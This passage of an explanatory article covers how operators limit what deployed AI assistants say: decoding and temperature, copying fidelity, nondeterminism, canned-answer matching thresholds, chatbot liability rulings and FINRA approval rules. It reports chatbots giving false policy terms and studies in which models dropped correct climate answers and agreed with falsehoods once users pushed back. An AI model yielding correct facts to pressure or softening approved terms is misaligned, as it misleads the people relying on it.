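# How far an operator can control what a deployed AI assistant says

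## What operators restrict and why

Companies and public bodies increasingly use AI assistants to answer questions, for example in an airline's help window, a bank's chat service or a ministry's information line. Many of these assistants run on a large language model, a statistical system that learns from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Organisations use such models because they can answer questions nobody foresaw, but this also means they can give answers nobody has checked. An organisation that would not let a new employee improvise on refunds or drug doses usually wants to limit unchecked answers from an assistant too.

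A deployed assistant involves three parties. The developer trains the model and sets the rules for how others may use it. The operator is the company or public body that deploys an assistant built on the model, which is usually someone else's. The user is the person typing to the assistant. The assistant appears under the operator's name, and it is mostly the operator who wants to limit what it says.

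### From question to reply

When a passenger asks an airline's chat assistant how long they have to request a refund, the operator's software puts a system prompt in front of the question before sending both to the model. The system prompt contains standing instructions on what to answer and how. In many deployments, the software also searches a collection of documents and adds the few passages that best match the question, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. They call a reply grounded when the passages support it, whether or not the passages are true. If the airline's refund page gives an outdated deadline, a grounded reply will repeat it.

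A model writes in tokens, each a word or piece of a word. At every step, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Decoding turns these probabilities into text by selecting one token, adding it to the text so far and feeding the longer text back into the model, until a special token marks the end. An operator with access to the decoding process can use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break a set rule. Many operators have no such access or don't use it.

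The software may test the draft with an output check before or while the passenger sees it. If the draft fails, the passenger gets something else, often a fixed apology. Older assistants select from answers that people wrote in advance. When no approved answer fits the question, they send a no-match message, such as "I didn't understand that."

The operator writes the instructions, chooses the documents and can inspect the output, but a model that the operator did not train generates the text.

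### Five things an operator may try to fix

The airline might approve the sentence "Refund requests must be received within 90 days of the ticket's issue date." What that approval covers is less obvious than it looks.

If the operator approved the wording, the assistant can use only that exact text. "We need to have your request no later than 90 days after your ticket's issue date" would not be allowed, though no passenger would be worse off for reading it. If the operator approved the claim, meaning the factual content in any words, that paraphrase is fine. The risk is then a paraphrase that changes the claim, such as "You can ask for a refund up to 90 days after travel". A passenger who bought a ticket on 1 March for a flight on 20 June would think the deadline was 18 September, when it was 30 May, three weeks before the flight.

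Smaller errors matter too. "Send us your request within 90 days of the issue date" moves the deadline from the day the request arrives to the day the passenger sends it, even though it reads like a less formal version of the approved sentence. Whoever checks the assistant's claims has to decide which of these differences matter, whereas a check on wording only tests whether two strings match.

An operator can also restrict which documents the assistant draws on. This is separate from controlling what the assistant claims, because the model can have the right refund page in its input and still produce "after travel". A reply can also use the airline's approved wording but take it from an unapproved source, such as a travel forum that quoted the airline exactly.

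Topic restrictions control which subjects an assistant will discuss, but not what it says about them. If an airline allows questions about refunds and blocks questions about visas, its assistant could still answer a refund question with "90 days after travel" when the airline's policy is different.

Finally, position is the side the assistant takes where people disagree. Suppose a passenger asks whether the airline's 90-day deadline is fair. The assistant gives the deadline correctly, from the right page, and adds that the passenger has every reason to feel cheated. The airline approves of every fact in that reply but still wouldn't want the assistant to give it. A government whose assistant is supposed to defend a policy has the same worry on a larger scale.

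Suppose a passenger has a promotional fare that the airline never refunds. She asks how to get her money back, and the assistant replies with the exact approved sentence. The reply is accurate and meets the operator's restrictions on wording, claims, sources, topics and positions. But it is the wrong reply to give her, because she will reasonably conclude that she can get a refund if she hurries.

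### Control as a probability

A workable definition of control is the probability that a reply falls inside the approved set. Write $A(q)$ for the set of replies that the operator would accept to a question $q$, $r$ for the reply that the assistant gives, and $P(q)$ for the share of all questions that are $q$. Then

$$\text{control} = \sum_q P(q)\; P\big(r \in A(q) \mid q\big).$$

The figure means nothing until somebody specifies $A$. The same assistant might reproduce the approved sentence in 2 replies out of 100, state the approved claim in 95 and stay on the subject of refunds in 99, so its control is 0.02, 0.95 or 0.99 depending on what the operator meant to fix. A figure measured on passengers with cancelled flights also does not apply to people trying to trick the assistant, because they send different questions. At 10,000 questions a day, control of 0.999 still leaves about ten unapproved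 replies.

The definition does not require a reply to be true or useful to the person asking. The reply to the passenger on the promotional fare counts as a success if the airline put that sentence in the approved set for refund questions. If the set includes "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", an assistant that sends this line to everybody has control of exactly 1 and helps no one. Limiting $A(q)$ to replies that are true and right for the particular user could address this, but the operator would have to know the correct answer to every question, for every fare, before drawing up the set, and would then have little need for a model to write the answers.

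### Liability for false statements

Operators restrict what an assistant says partly to protect their reputation and partly to limit their legal risk. The best-known legal case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The website's chatbot told him that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", but its reply linked to a page saying that the airline did not accept bereavement requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied on 17 November, and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had provided "misleading words"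 and noted the problem so that the airline could update it, but the two sides still could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because Air Canada gave no reason why customers should trust one part of its site over another, or check the two against each other. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had a duty to its customer to take reasonable care to be accurate and did not do so, and Moffatt lost money by relying on the inaccurate information.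 Damages were C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision doesn't establish that the case involved generative AI, because Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The wrong sentence could have come from a script that one employee wrote and another approved. In that case, the airline had complete control over the wording and still lost. The decision is also a weak precedent because Rivers decided the case on documents, without an oral hearing, and Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff without submitting the relevant text.

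A German court has since ruled the same way in a case that did concern an AI chatbot. Aesthetify GmbH sells Botox and laser treatments. In answer to a question, the chatbot on its website described its two managing directors, both doctors, as "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery", a title neither man held, according to the lawyer Martin Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026). The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued for an order to stop and for the cost of its warning letter, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour. The court treated the chatbot's replies as the company's own conduct, according to the law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. It also rejected the defence that a chatbot is a third party. Another firm's note, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), describes the holding as consistent with the Canadian one.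 The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, and CMS's case summary, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), lists leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Air Canada had to make a single payment, whereas Aesthetify, if the judgment stands, has to keep its chatbot from repeating the statements to any future visitor who asks. Because a generative model's output is probabilistic, Aesthetify can make a repeat less likely but may not be able to rule it out.

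Later the same month, a Munich court extended similar reasoning to search. LG München I (2026) makes a search engine's operator directly liable for AI-written overviews that contain untrue and damaging statements about companies, because the overviews are the operator's own content rather than just a list of results. A search overview is quite different from a customer-service assistant, but all three rulings concern false or damaging statements. An operator who reads them will therefore want to control the assistant's claims first, and its exact wording only where the wording affects the claim.

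### A duty to approve: FINRA Rule 2210

Some operators must approve certain messages before using them. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation, oversees broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers. Under FINRA's Rule 2210, *Communications with the Public*, whether a message needs advance approval depends largely on how many people receive it. A written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 calendar days is a retail communication, and a registered principal (an appropriately qualified supervisor) must approve it before use. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the firm must supervise but need not approve in advance. Posts in an interactive online forum are also exempt from advance approval, as are messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products.

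Messages in every category must be fair and balanced, and a firm may not omit a material fact if the omission makes the message misleading in context. The airline's sentence would probably fail that test if it were sent to the passenger with the promotional fare. FINRA also explains in its published answers on the rule that a firm may not use a link to correct a message that is misleading on its face, which is close to what Air Canada tried to do in its defence.

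In May 2024 FINRA said that a chatbot's message may be correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication (for professional investors only), depending on its nature and how many people receive it. Firms are responsible for AI-generated messages just as they are for human ones. FINRA did not say how to count recipients, which is difficult when a chatbot's wording can vary. If an assistant gives the same fixed paragraph promoting one of the firm's funds to a twenty-sixth customer in a month, the paragraph looks like a retail communication that a principal should have approved. If a model rewords the paragraph each time, the firm could argue that it has sent 26 separate pieces of correspondence. On that reading, a firm that controls its assistant's wording more tightly has a heavier duty, which FINRA is unlikely to have intended.

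In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026), FINRA described advance approval as challenging to apply to AI-generated messages, because the standard depends on distribution and content and because AI can produce many messages quickly. It proposed to drop the blanket requirement and have firms write their own procedures for deciding which kinds of retail message need a principal's approval first, based on factors such as the product's complexity and whether the message appears tailored to an individual. Firms that don't review every message in advance would have to train staff, document the training and follow up. The content standards would not change. Comments closed on 11 September 2026, and the existing rule applies until a change takes effect.

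The same notice contains some evidence that approval by a supervisor misses many violations. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had filed after first use and found 10 percent of them noncompliant. Of the 4,501 filed before first use, 24 percent were noncompliant. A principal, who is a qualified supervisor, must approve a communication before the firm files it, so all of these were supposed to have been approved already. Firms have to file only certain kinds of communication, so the rate for everything they send may well differ.

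FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) suggests that firms supervise generative AI after deployment by storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version was in use and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. It sets no fixed procedure. A firm that relies on such checks alone will find a bad reply only after a customer has read it.

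## Why a generative model rewords approved text

An airline can put its approved refund sentence in the system prompt, and the model may still reword it. The model generates its reply token by token rather than pasting in the approved sentence, and each token carries a small chance of a word that nobody approved.

### Probabilities and temperature

To choose a token, the model first turns all the text so far into a list of numbers, $h$. Training has also given it a list of numbers $w_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. Combining the two lists gives the token a score, $z_v = w_v^\top h$, and the scores become probabilities:

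$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) gives this standard calculation without $T$, which is the same as setting $T$ to 1. $T$ is the temperature, a setting that operators can often choose. Suppose that only three tokens can follow "Refund requests must be": "received" with probability 0.90, "submitted" with 0.07 and "made" with 0.03. A temperature of 0.5 raises "received" to 0.993, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.68. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token every time.

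An operator who wants fixed wording will naturally lower the temperature, which helps when the approved word is already the most likely one. If the approved word "submitted" has a probability of 0.51 and "received" has 0.49, the model produces "submitted" every time at temperature 0, but only about half the time at temperature 1.

### Copying from the input

Including the approved sentence in the model's input changes $h$, and therefore every score. The score for "Received" might rise from 0.30 without the sentence to 0.99 with it. Training gives models many examples of this kind of repetition. According to Godey and Artzi, about 60 percent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of training text, have appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch.

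A model could copy a text by position or by context. To copy by position, it would look up the 17th token of the source when writing the 17th token of the copy. To copy by context, it would find where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the input, then write whatever followed them there. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, argue that language models use an imperfect mixture of the two, and found signs of both in small models they trained to copy.

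Matching by context goes wrong when the input contains the same few tokens twice. An airline's fare rules may well have "must be received within 90 days" under one fare and "must be received within 30 days" under another. The words "must be received within" fit both rules, so a model could copy the approved wording for the wrong fare. A model that also takes account of the fare's name will get this right.

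Godey and Artzi tried giving models a separate component for copying. If $\lambda$ is the probability that the model copies at a given step, the next token comes from a mixture:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{write}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

The addition improved predictions at every model size tested, up to 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Even with this component, copying is still probabilistic. The model estimates $\lambda$ again at each token, and $p_{\text{copy}}$ covers everything in the input, including what the passenger typed.

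### The odds for a 60-token sentence

If the model copies each token of an approved text correctly with probability $c$, it reproduces a 60-token sentence (roughly 45 English words) exactly with probability $c^{60}$. That is 74 percent at $c = 0.995$ and 94 percent at $c = 0.999$. For a 300-token paragraph, the probabilities are 22 and 74 percent. To keep 99.9 percent of its 60-token sentences intact, the airline needs a model that gets at most about one token in 60,000 wrong.

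The formula treats the tokens as independent, but departures from the approved text come in runs. A reply that opens with "You'll need to" instead of "Refund requests must" has to change much of what follows to stay grammatical. If a tester finds that 0.5 percent of all tokens are wrong, and a broken sentence typically has ten wrong tokens, then only 3 sentences in 100 are broken, while the formula predicts 26. Counting intact sentences instead of wrong tokens avoids this error.

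### Tests of verbatim copying

Current large models copy short passages very well when the instructions ask for it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and 222 synthetic clinical questions to answer from them. The system prompt required a short word-for-word quote after each clinical claim, and software checked whether the quote appeared in the section the model cited. Eleven models gave a matching quote for at least 90 percent of their claims. Three small models did so for only 36 to 57 percent, partly because they left out quotes.

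Of the quotes that the models did supply, all of Claude Opus 5's passed, as did 98.9 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's and 69.0 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Opus 5 supplied more than 600 quotes, but even with no failures in a sample that size, its true failure rate could plausibly be nearly 0.5 percent, or about 50 altered quotes a day for an airline that gets 10,000 questions a day. The check also allowed differences in case and formatting, and ellipses in the middle of a quote. An ellipsis can remove an exception, so an operator who cares about terms would want to reject those quotes. The quotes were also only part of each answer, and the sentences that the models wrote around them often made claims that went beyond the quotes.

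Long and repetitive text is much harder to copy. In June 2026 Wen and colleagues asked five leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to copy strings made of only two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 units long, and to reproduce lists of 200 to 500 numbers in a slightly different format. The strings were all well within the models' length limits, yet every model failed on a substantial fraction of them, and accuracy on the longer ones often fell well below 50 percent.

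To test whether repetition caused the errors, the researchers built 1,000-symbol strings by repeating a short block and flipping some symbols at random. The three models in that test did worse when more of the blocks were left intact. Two of the five models in the main test ran with step-by-step reasoning off and another with it set low, so slower settings that allow more reasoning might do better. These strings look nothing like an approved refund sentence, but they are closer to a fee table, which has rows of similar numbers.

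### Different replies to the same question

At any temperature above zero, two passengers who type the same question can get different wording because the software draws tokens at random. Temperature zero should prevent this, but usually doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why.

The cause is rounding: computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split up their sums. The model's scores for the possible next tokens therefore differ very slightly between busy and quiet times, even when a passenger asks the same question.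 This usually doesn't change the text, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token.

Horace He's team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are true.

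When the team replaced the calculations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies came out identical. The repeatable versions are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built on this work to add repeatable output. An operator that runs its own model can turn this on, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on what the developer offers.

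Repeatability makes testing easier, because a reply that passed a test will come out the same for anyone who sends exactly the same input. It does not make the reply approved, and passengers rarely send identical inputs. "Can I get a refund?" and "can i get my money back" are different texts, so the model scores the possible tokens differently from the first token of its reply.

### Where the unapproved wording comes from

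Small differences in scores matter only if an unapproved word scores close to the approved one, and training produces many such words. After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further towards replies that people rate as helpful, which tend to be short, polite and personal. If a passenger writes that she missed her flight because of an illness, the assistant may reply, "I'm sorry to hear that. You generally have around 90 days from the issue date to get your request to us, and I'd be happy to start it for you." The sympathy is harmless, but "generally" and "around" make a fixed deadline sound flexible, and the assistant may not be able to start the request.

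These habits are stronger in some models than in others. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested systems that draft education plans for schoolchildren from interview transcripts. The models were told to give each concern in the parent's own words, but not explicitly that the quote had to be exact. DeepSeek-V3.2 quoted verbatim 95.0 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 46.9 percent. Ignoring punctuation raised GPT-5.4's figure to 59.4 percent, so most of its misses involved more than punctuation. The test used ten transcripts and does not separate summarising from softening. Still, much of GPT-5.4's rewording here is probably habit rather than inability, because it attached a verbatim quote to 98.3 percent of its claims in the clinical test, where it was told to copy exactly.

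Translation replaces every word of the approved sentence. If the airline approved only the English text, a passenger who writes in Spanish gets wording that nobody has checked, and the assistant can translate "must" as "deberían" (should) instead of "deben". The airline can approve a separate text for each language, but then it has to maintain them all.

*Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report from November 2026, gives some idea of how much replies vary by language. UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models for it, five of them in 13 languages. Average accuracy was 88.6 percent in English and about the same in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but 83.6 percent in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4 percent in Urdu and 78.3 percent in Swahili, according to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN news report carried by Global Issues. The researchers scored answers to climate questions,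 not translations of a fixed text, so an assistant with an approved English sentence in its input might do better or worse. The pattern suggests that an airline should worry more about its Swahili replies than its Spanish ones.

The model's input includes the earlier conversation as well as the approved text, and both affect its wording. If a passenger began by asking for short answers in plain English, the approved sentence is likely to come out shorter and plainer. Once the assistant has paraphrased the deadline, its later replies can copy either the approved wording or the paraphrase, which is more recent.

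A long conversation also leaves the approved text further back in the model's input. Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in up to 64,000 tokens of filler text, and their ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter models retrieved it between 14 and 58 percent of the time, depending on the design. The longest inputs were 16 times longer than anything in the models' initial training, so the figures illustrate the difficulty of retrieving distant text but are weak evidence of how often a commercial model would fail.

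An assistant may also change its answer when a passenger argues. Told that the deadline is 90 days, a passenger might reply, "I don't think that's right, my friend got her money back after five months," and the assistant may answer that the passenger is right and that exceptions are possible. For the UNESCO report, researchers challenged correct climate answers from 15 models, starting with plain disagreement and moving on to claims of expertise and invented evidence. All 15 models gave up some correct answers. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, a large drop that still left many answers correct.

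Accounts of the study differ on how many models agreed with false statements. Global Issues reports that the researchers could get some models to agree with falsehoods, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that every model eventually confirmed false statements.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, so the fake credentials and invented evidence added comparatively little. An operator should therefore be able to find most of the weakness by adding one line, "I don't think that's right", to each test question. The study tested the models' own answers about climate science, and an assistant that has been given the refund rule may be harder to sway. Public bodies still have reason to run the test. In *AI chatbots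 drop climate facts under pressure*, Thornhill Verma (2026) expects people who ask chatbots about governments' climate promises to hear largely what they already think.

Finally, the model can change. When a developer retires a version or the operator moves to a cheaper one, the same system prompt and documents begin to produce different text. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini attached a verbatim quote to 36.3 percent of its claims, GPT-5 mini to 99.1 percent, and GPT-5.4 mini, a later model in the same line, to 96.5 percent.

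*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the same model's replies can differ significantly when the number or version of the chips running it changes. The effect is strongest in models that reason at length before answering, because an early rounding difference can change the rest of the reasoning. An operator's tests may therefore not predict the assistant's replies after a hardware change.

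### Harmless and harmful rewording

Rewording approved text does damage when it changes the few words that set the terms. Suppose an airline has approved this sentence: "We may refund the booking fee if we cancel your flight more than 14 days before departure, except on promotional fares."

| Rewording | What changed | Who could be misled |
|---|---|---|
| "more than two weeks before departure" | Nothing that matters | Nobody |
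| "at least 14 days before departure" | Number | A passenger whose flight the airline cancels exactly 14 days ahead |
| "We will refund the booking fee" | Modal verb | Everyone to whom the airline would have refused the refund |
| "if the flight is cancelled or you change your plans" | Condition | A passenger who decides not to travel |
| "except on promotional fares" left out | Exception | A passenger on a promotional fare |

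String comparison fails all five. Counting the changed words does worse, because replacing "may" with "will" changes only one word but turns a possibility into a promise.

The habits described above tend to introduce errors in the terms more than in the rest of the text. A softer tone affects modal verbs and numbers, a summary drops conditions and exceptions first because they take up space, and a passenger who argues is nearly always arguing about one of the terms. Suppose 8 tokens in a 60-token sentence carry the terms, and the model copies each token correctly 99.5 percent of the time. If errors fell evenly on all tokens, most would be harmless: all eight tokens would survive 96 percent of the time, and the whole sentence 74 percent. Because the errors don't fall evenly, the true figure for the eight tokens could be well below 96 percent.

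The assistant can also reproduce the approved text exactly and still change its terms by adding, "Don't worry, we can usually be flexible about this."

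## Choosing among answers written in advance

An operator can prevent rewording and unapproved additions by not letting a model write anything the user sees. Instead, staff write a set of answers in advance, and software picks one for each question. Someone has approved every word the user reads, but the answer may not fit the question.

### How the software picks an answer

Staff store each answer with at least one question that it fits. An embedding model then turns every stored question into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same with the passenger's question $q$, and the software compares $q$ with each stored question $x$ by their cosine similarity:

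$$\text{sim}(q,x)=\frac{v_q\cdot v_x}{\lVert v_q\rVert\,\lVert v_x\rVert}$$

Two vectors that point in exactly the same direction score 1. With only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. If $h$ is the stored question with the highest score and $a_h$ is its answer, the assistant replies as follows:

$$\text{reply}(q)=\begin{cases}a_h & \text{if } \text{sim}(q,h)\ge\tau\\ \text{no-match message} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

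The operator sets the threshold $\tau$. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, give nearly the same rule for reusing vetted answers. In their design, a question that scores below the threshold goes to a language model.

Other assistants classify the question's intent. A classifier gives each intent on a fixed list a probability, such as 0.81 for "refund deadline" and 0.07 for "baggage allowance". The software sends the answer for the top intent if its probability is high enough. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a question about something missing from the list can still score highly for an unrelated intent. A "none of these" category reduces this problem.

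Sometimes the right answer depends on a fact the passenger hasn't mentioned. The software can send an approved follow-up question, such as "Is your ticket a promotional fare?", before it chooses an answer.

### Approved text that answers another question

Suppose an airline's assistant gets 1,000 questions, and the airline has an approved answer to 850 of them. The software sends the right answer to 765, a wrong one to 34 and the no-match message to 51. The other 150 questions have no approved answer and should all get the no-match message, but 30 score above the threshold and get an answer anyway. Of the 829 answers the assistant sends, 64, or 7.7 percent, are wrong for the question.

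All of those replies are approved text, so the airline's control over wording is exactly 1. If only the reply that fits each question counts as approved, control is 0.885, from 765 right answers and 120 correct no-match messages. The airline can't find the replies that don't fit by searching its logs for unapproved text, because their wording was approved.

Nearly half of the wrong answers were to questions that the airline had never written an answer for. A tester who tried only questions with an approved answer would see 34 wrong answers out of 799, or 4.3 percent, and would underestimate the problem.

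### What a higher threshold costs

The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. The right-hand column below shows what might happen to the same 1,000 questions.

| Outcome | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 765 | 600 |
| Wrong answer, though a right one existed | 34 | 12 |
| Answer sent though none fitted | 30 | 8 |
| No match, though a right answer existed | 51 | 238 |
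| No match, correctly | 120 | 142 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers sent | 7.7% | 3.2% |

The change removes 44 wrong answers and 165 right ones, so 209 more passengers get the no-match message. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about five times as much harm as a no-match message (209/44 is 4.75). A wrong answer about seat colours probably doesn't do that much harm, but one about a refund deadline easily could.

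Real measurements show the same pattern. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed about 210,000 chat requests and web searches through software that reused an earlier answer whenever a new question was similar enough to an old one. The software selected answers by the rule above, although the answers were not approved texts. Their error rate is counted over all requests, so the last column below divides it by the share of requests answered.

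| Requests | Threshold | Answered | Wrong, of all requests | Wrong, of answers sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Chat | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.16% | 7.1% |
| Chat | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.68% | 7.4% |
| Search | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40.1% |
| Search | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.66% | 16.6% |
| Search | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.37% | 12.6% |

On the chat requests, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of answers without making the remaining ones more reliable. Labelling errors probably explain part of this result. When people checked pairs scoring between 0.97 and 0.99, about 80 percent of the answers labelled wrong would have been fine. The true error rates at high thresholds are therefore lower than the measured ones, though the labelling errors don't affect the number of answers lost.

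The software can also fail to find an approved answer that it has stored. Singh and colleagues built a store covering the subjects that had made up 60 percent of past requests, with one stored question for each. At thresholds chosen for an error rate of about 1 to 2 percent, the stored answers reached only 8.2 percent of later chat requests and 2.2 percent of searches. An airline should do better, because passengers ask it about far fewer subjects than people ask a search engine, and staff can store many phrasings of each question. It still needs to measure how often its answers reach the people who need them, because counting the answers in the store would greatly overstate this.

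A single threshold may also suit some answers badly. Xin and Abouelseoud tested vCache, a method that learns a separate threshold for each stored answer and keeps errors below a chosen rate. It kept errors to at most 0.2 percent of chat requests but answered no more than 3.6 percent of them. vCache can use a stored answer only after several questions have matched it, and this test added a new entry with every request. An airline with 300 stored answers and 10,000 questions a day would accumulate those matches much faster.

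### Checking a close match

A similarity score measures how alike two questions are, but the right choice depends on whether they have the same answer. Xin and Abouelseoud point out that "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" score as very similar but need different answers. For the airline, "What do I get if I cancel my flight?" and "What do I get if you cancel my flight?" differ by one word, but the correct answers may differ by several hundred dollars.

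Simple rules catch some of these. The caching system in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) rejects a match if either question names something that the other doesn't, such as the iPhone 16 in one and the iPhone 16 Pro in the other. In a test of 20 deliberately confusing pairs with a fairly loose similarity threshold, similarity alone would have accepted all of them, and the name check blocked 15. Xin and Abouelseoud tried requiring both questions to have the same main verb, which stops a question about how to pause something from matching one about how to cancel it. The rule could not separate "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio", and it would not help with the two flight questions either.

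A second model can instead read the question and the proposed answer and judge whether they fit. With a perfect judge of borderline matches, Xin and Abouelseoud's software could have answered up to 20.6 percentage points more of the chat requests and 27.9 points more of the searches at the same error rate. A small ready-made model gained only 0.9 to 3.1 points on chat, and on searches it did worse than the plain threshold at five of six settings. After training on borderline pairs from the same kind of traffic, it beat the plain threshold at all 18 settings tested across three datasets, by up to 6.9 points on chat and 2.3 on searches. It added only about 9 to 19 milliseconds to the average request.

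Training can also make the model worse when customers' questions or the company's answers change. Training raised the chance that the model would score a suitable match above an unsuitable one from 67 to 72 percent on Amazon's customer-support messages from Twitter, but lowered it from 86 to 68 percent on Comcast's. The researchers traced this drop to a shift in the data. In the earlier Comcast messages used for training, 1.0 percent of borderline matches were suitable, compared with 5.2 percent in the later messages used for testing. An airline that changes its fares or rewrites its answers should expect to retest its judge.

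A large language model may judge better. In a check by Singh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human reviewers on 99 of 100 borderline pairs, although a sample that small can't rule out a disagreement rate of 5 percent. They ran their judge in the background to avoid slowing replies, so its approval helps only people who ask later. In their simulation, a perfect judge used this way raised the share of requests that got a vetted answer from 8.2 to 19.4 percent for chat and from 2.2 to 8.6 percent for searches.

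### Ask Jamie

In October 2021, a user of the Singapore health ministry's website wrote to its chatbot, Ask Jamie, "My daughter tested Covid positive. What should I do". The chatbot advised practising safe sex or abstaining during a partner's pregnancy. When someone asked where to get a rapid Covid test, it replied that polyclinics and private clinics had the polio vaccine. Malay Mail (2021) reports that the ministry disabled the chatbot on 4 October, after screenshots spread online, and called the replies "misaligned".

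Ask Jamie chose both replies from answers written in advance. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, developed it to answer common questions on government websites, and by 2021 it was on 70 of them, with a separate version for each agency. According to GovTech (2019), it looked for keywords in a question and was trained on a large collection of questions and answers. The advice about safe sex was presumably sound as an answer to the question it was written for, perhaps one about an infection that can harm an unborn child.

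The ministry did not explain the mismatch in its statement. Perhaps this version had no suitable answer about a family member with Covid, and the closest answer it did have scored above the threshold. The question would then belong with the 30 in the worked example that should have got a no-match message.

In GovTech's *Winning by Innovating* (2016), an official put the chatbot's overall accuracy at 90 percent on 130,000 questions a month, and 60 percent of surveyed users found the answers useful. At that volume, 90 percent accuracy means about 13,000 inaccurate replies a month. The average doesn't show whether any of them are as absurd as giving safe-sex advice to a parent whose child has Covid.

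Staff used to write 10 to 15 phrasings of each question so that the older chatbots would recognise it. Hirdaramani describes in *Is it time to say goodbye to ‘Ask Jamie’?* how GovTech replaced this work with vector matching, which can find an approved answer even when the question is in Singlish, Singapore's local form of English. GovTech was also developing a tool that would draft new question-and-answer pairs from government documents, for a person to review before an agency used them.

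### When nothing matches

In the worked example, 171 people get the no-match message, and the airline had an answer for 51 of them. If the message is "I didn't understand that," those 51 may well get their answer by rephrasing. The message misleads the other 120, because no rephrasing will reach an answer that doesn't exist. The software cannot tell the two groups apart, or it would have answered the first, so a better message suggests one more attempt and offers a way to reach a person.

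Ask Jamie could pass a question to an official through a form or live chat, along with the conversation so far, so the user did not have to start again. GovTech also planned to group unanswered questions by subject, so that agencies could see which answers to write next. Wrongly answered questions never appear on such a list, because the software has recorded them as matches, so someone has to read the conversations to find them.

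### Drafting in private, then choosing

Comparing questions with questions works badly in the middle of a conversation. "Do you have it in stock?" means nothing until the software knows what "it" is. Parlant, a framework for building customer-service assistants, deals with this by having a language model draft a reply that the customer never sees. Parlant's *Canned Responses* gives four steps:

1. The model drafts a reply using the conversation, the operator's instructions and any data it has looked up.
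2. The software retrieves the approved replies most relevant to the draft.
3. It fills in any blanks in them, such as an account balance.
4. The model selects the one that best fits the draft, and the customer receives that.

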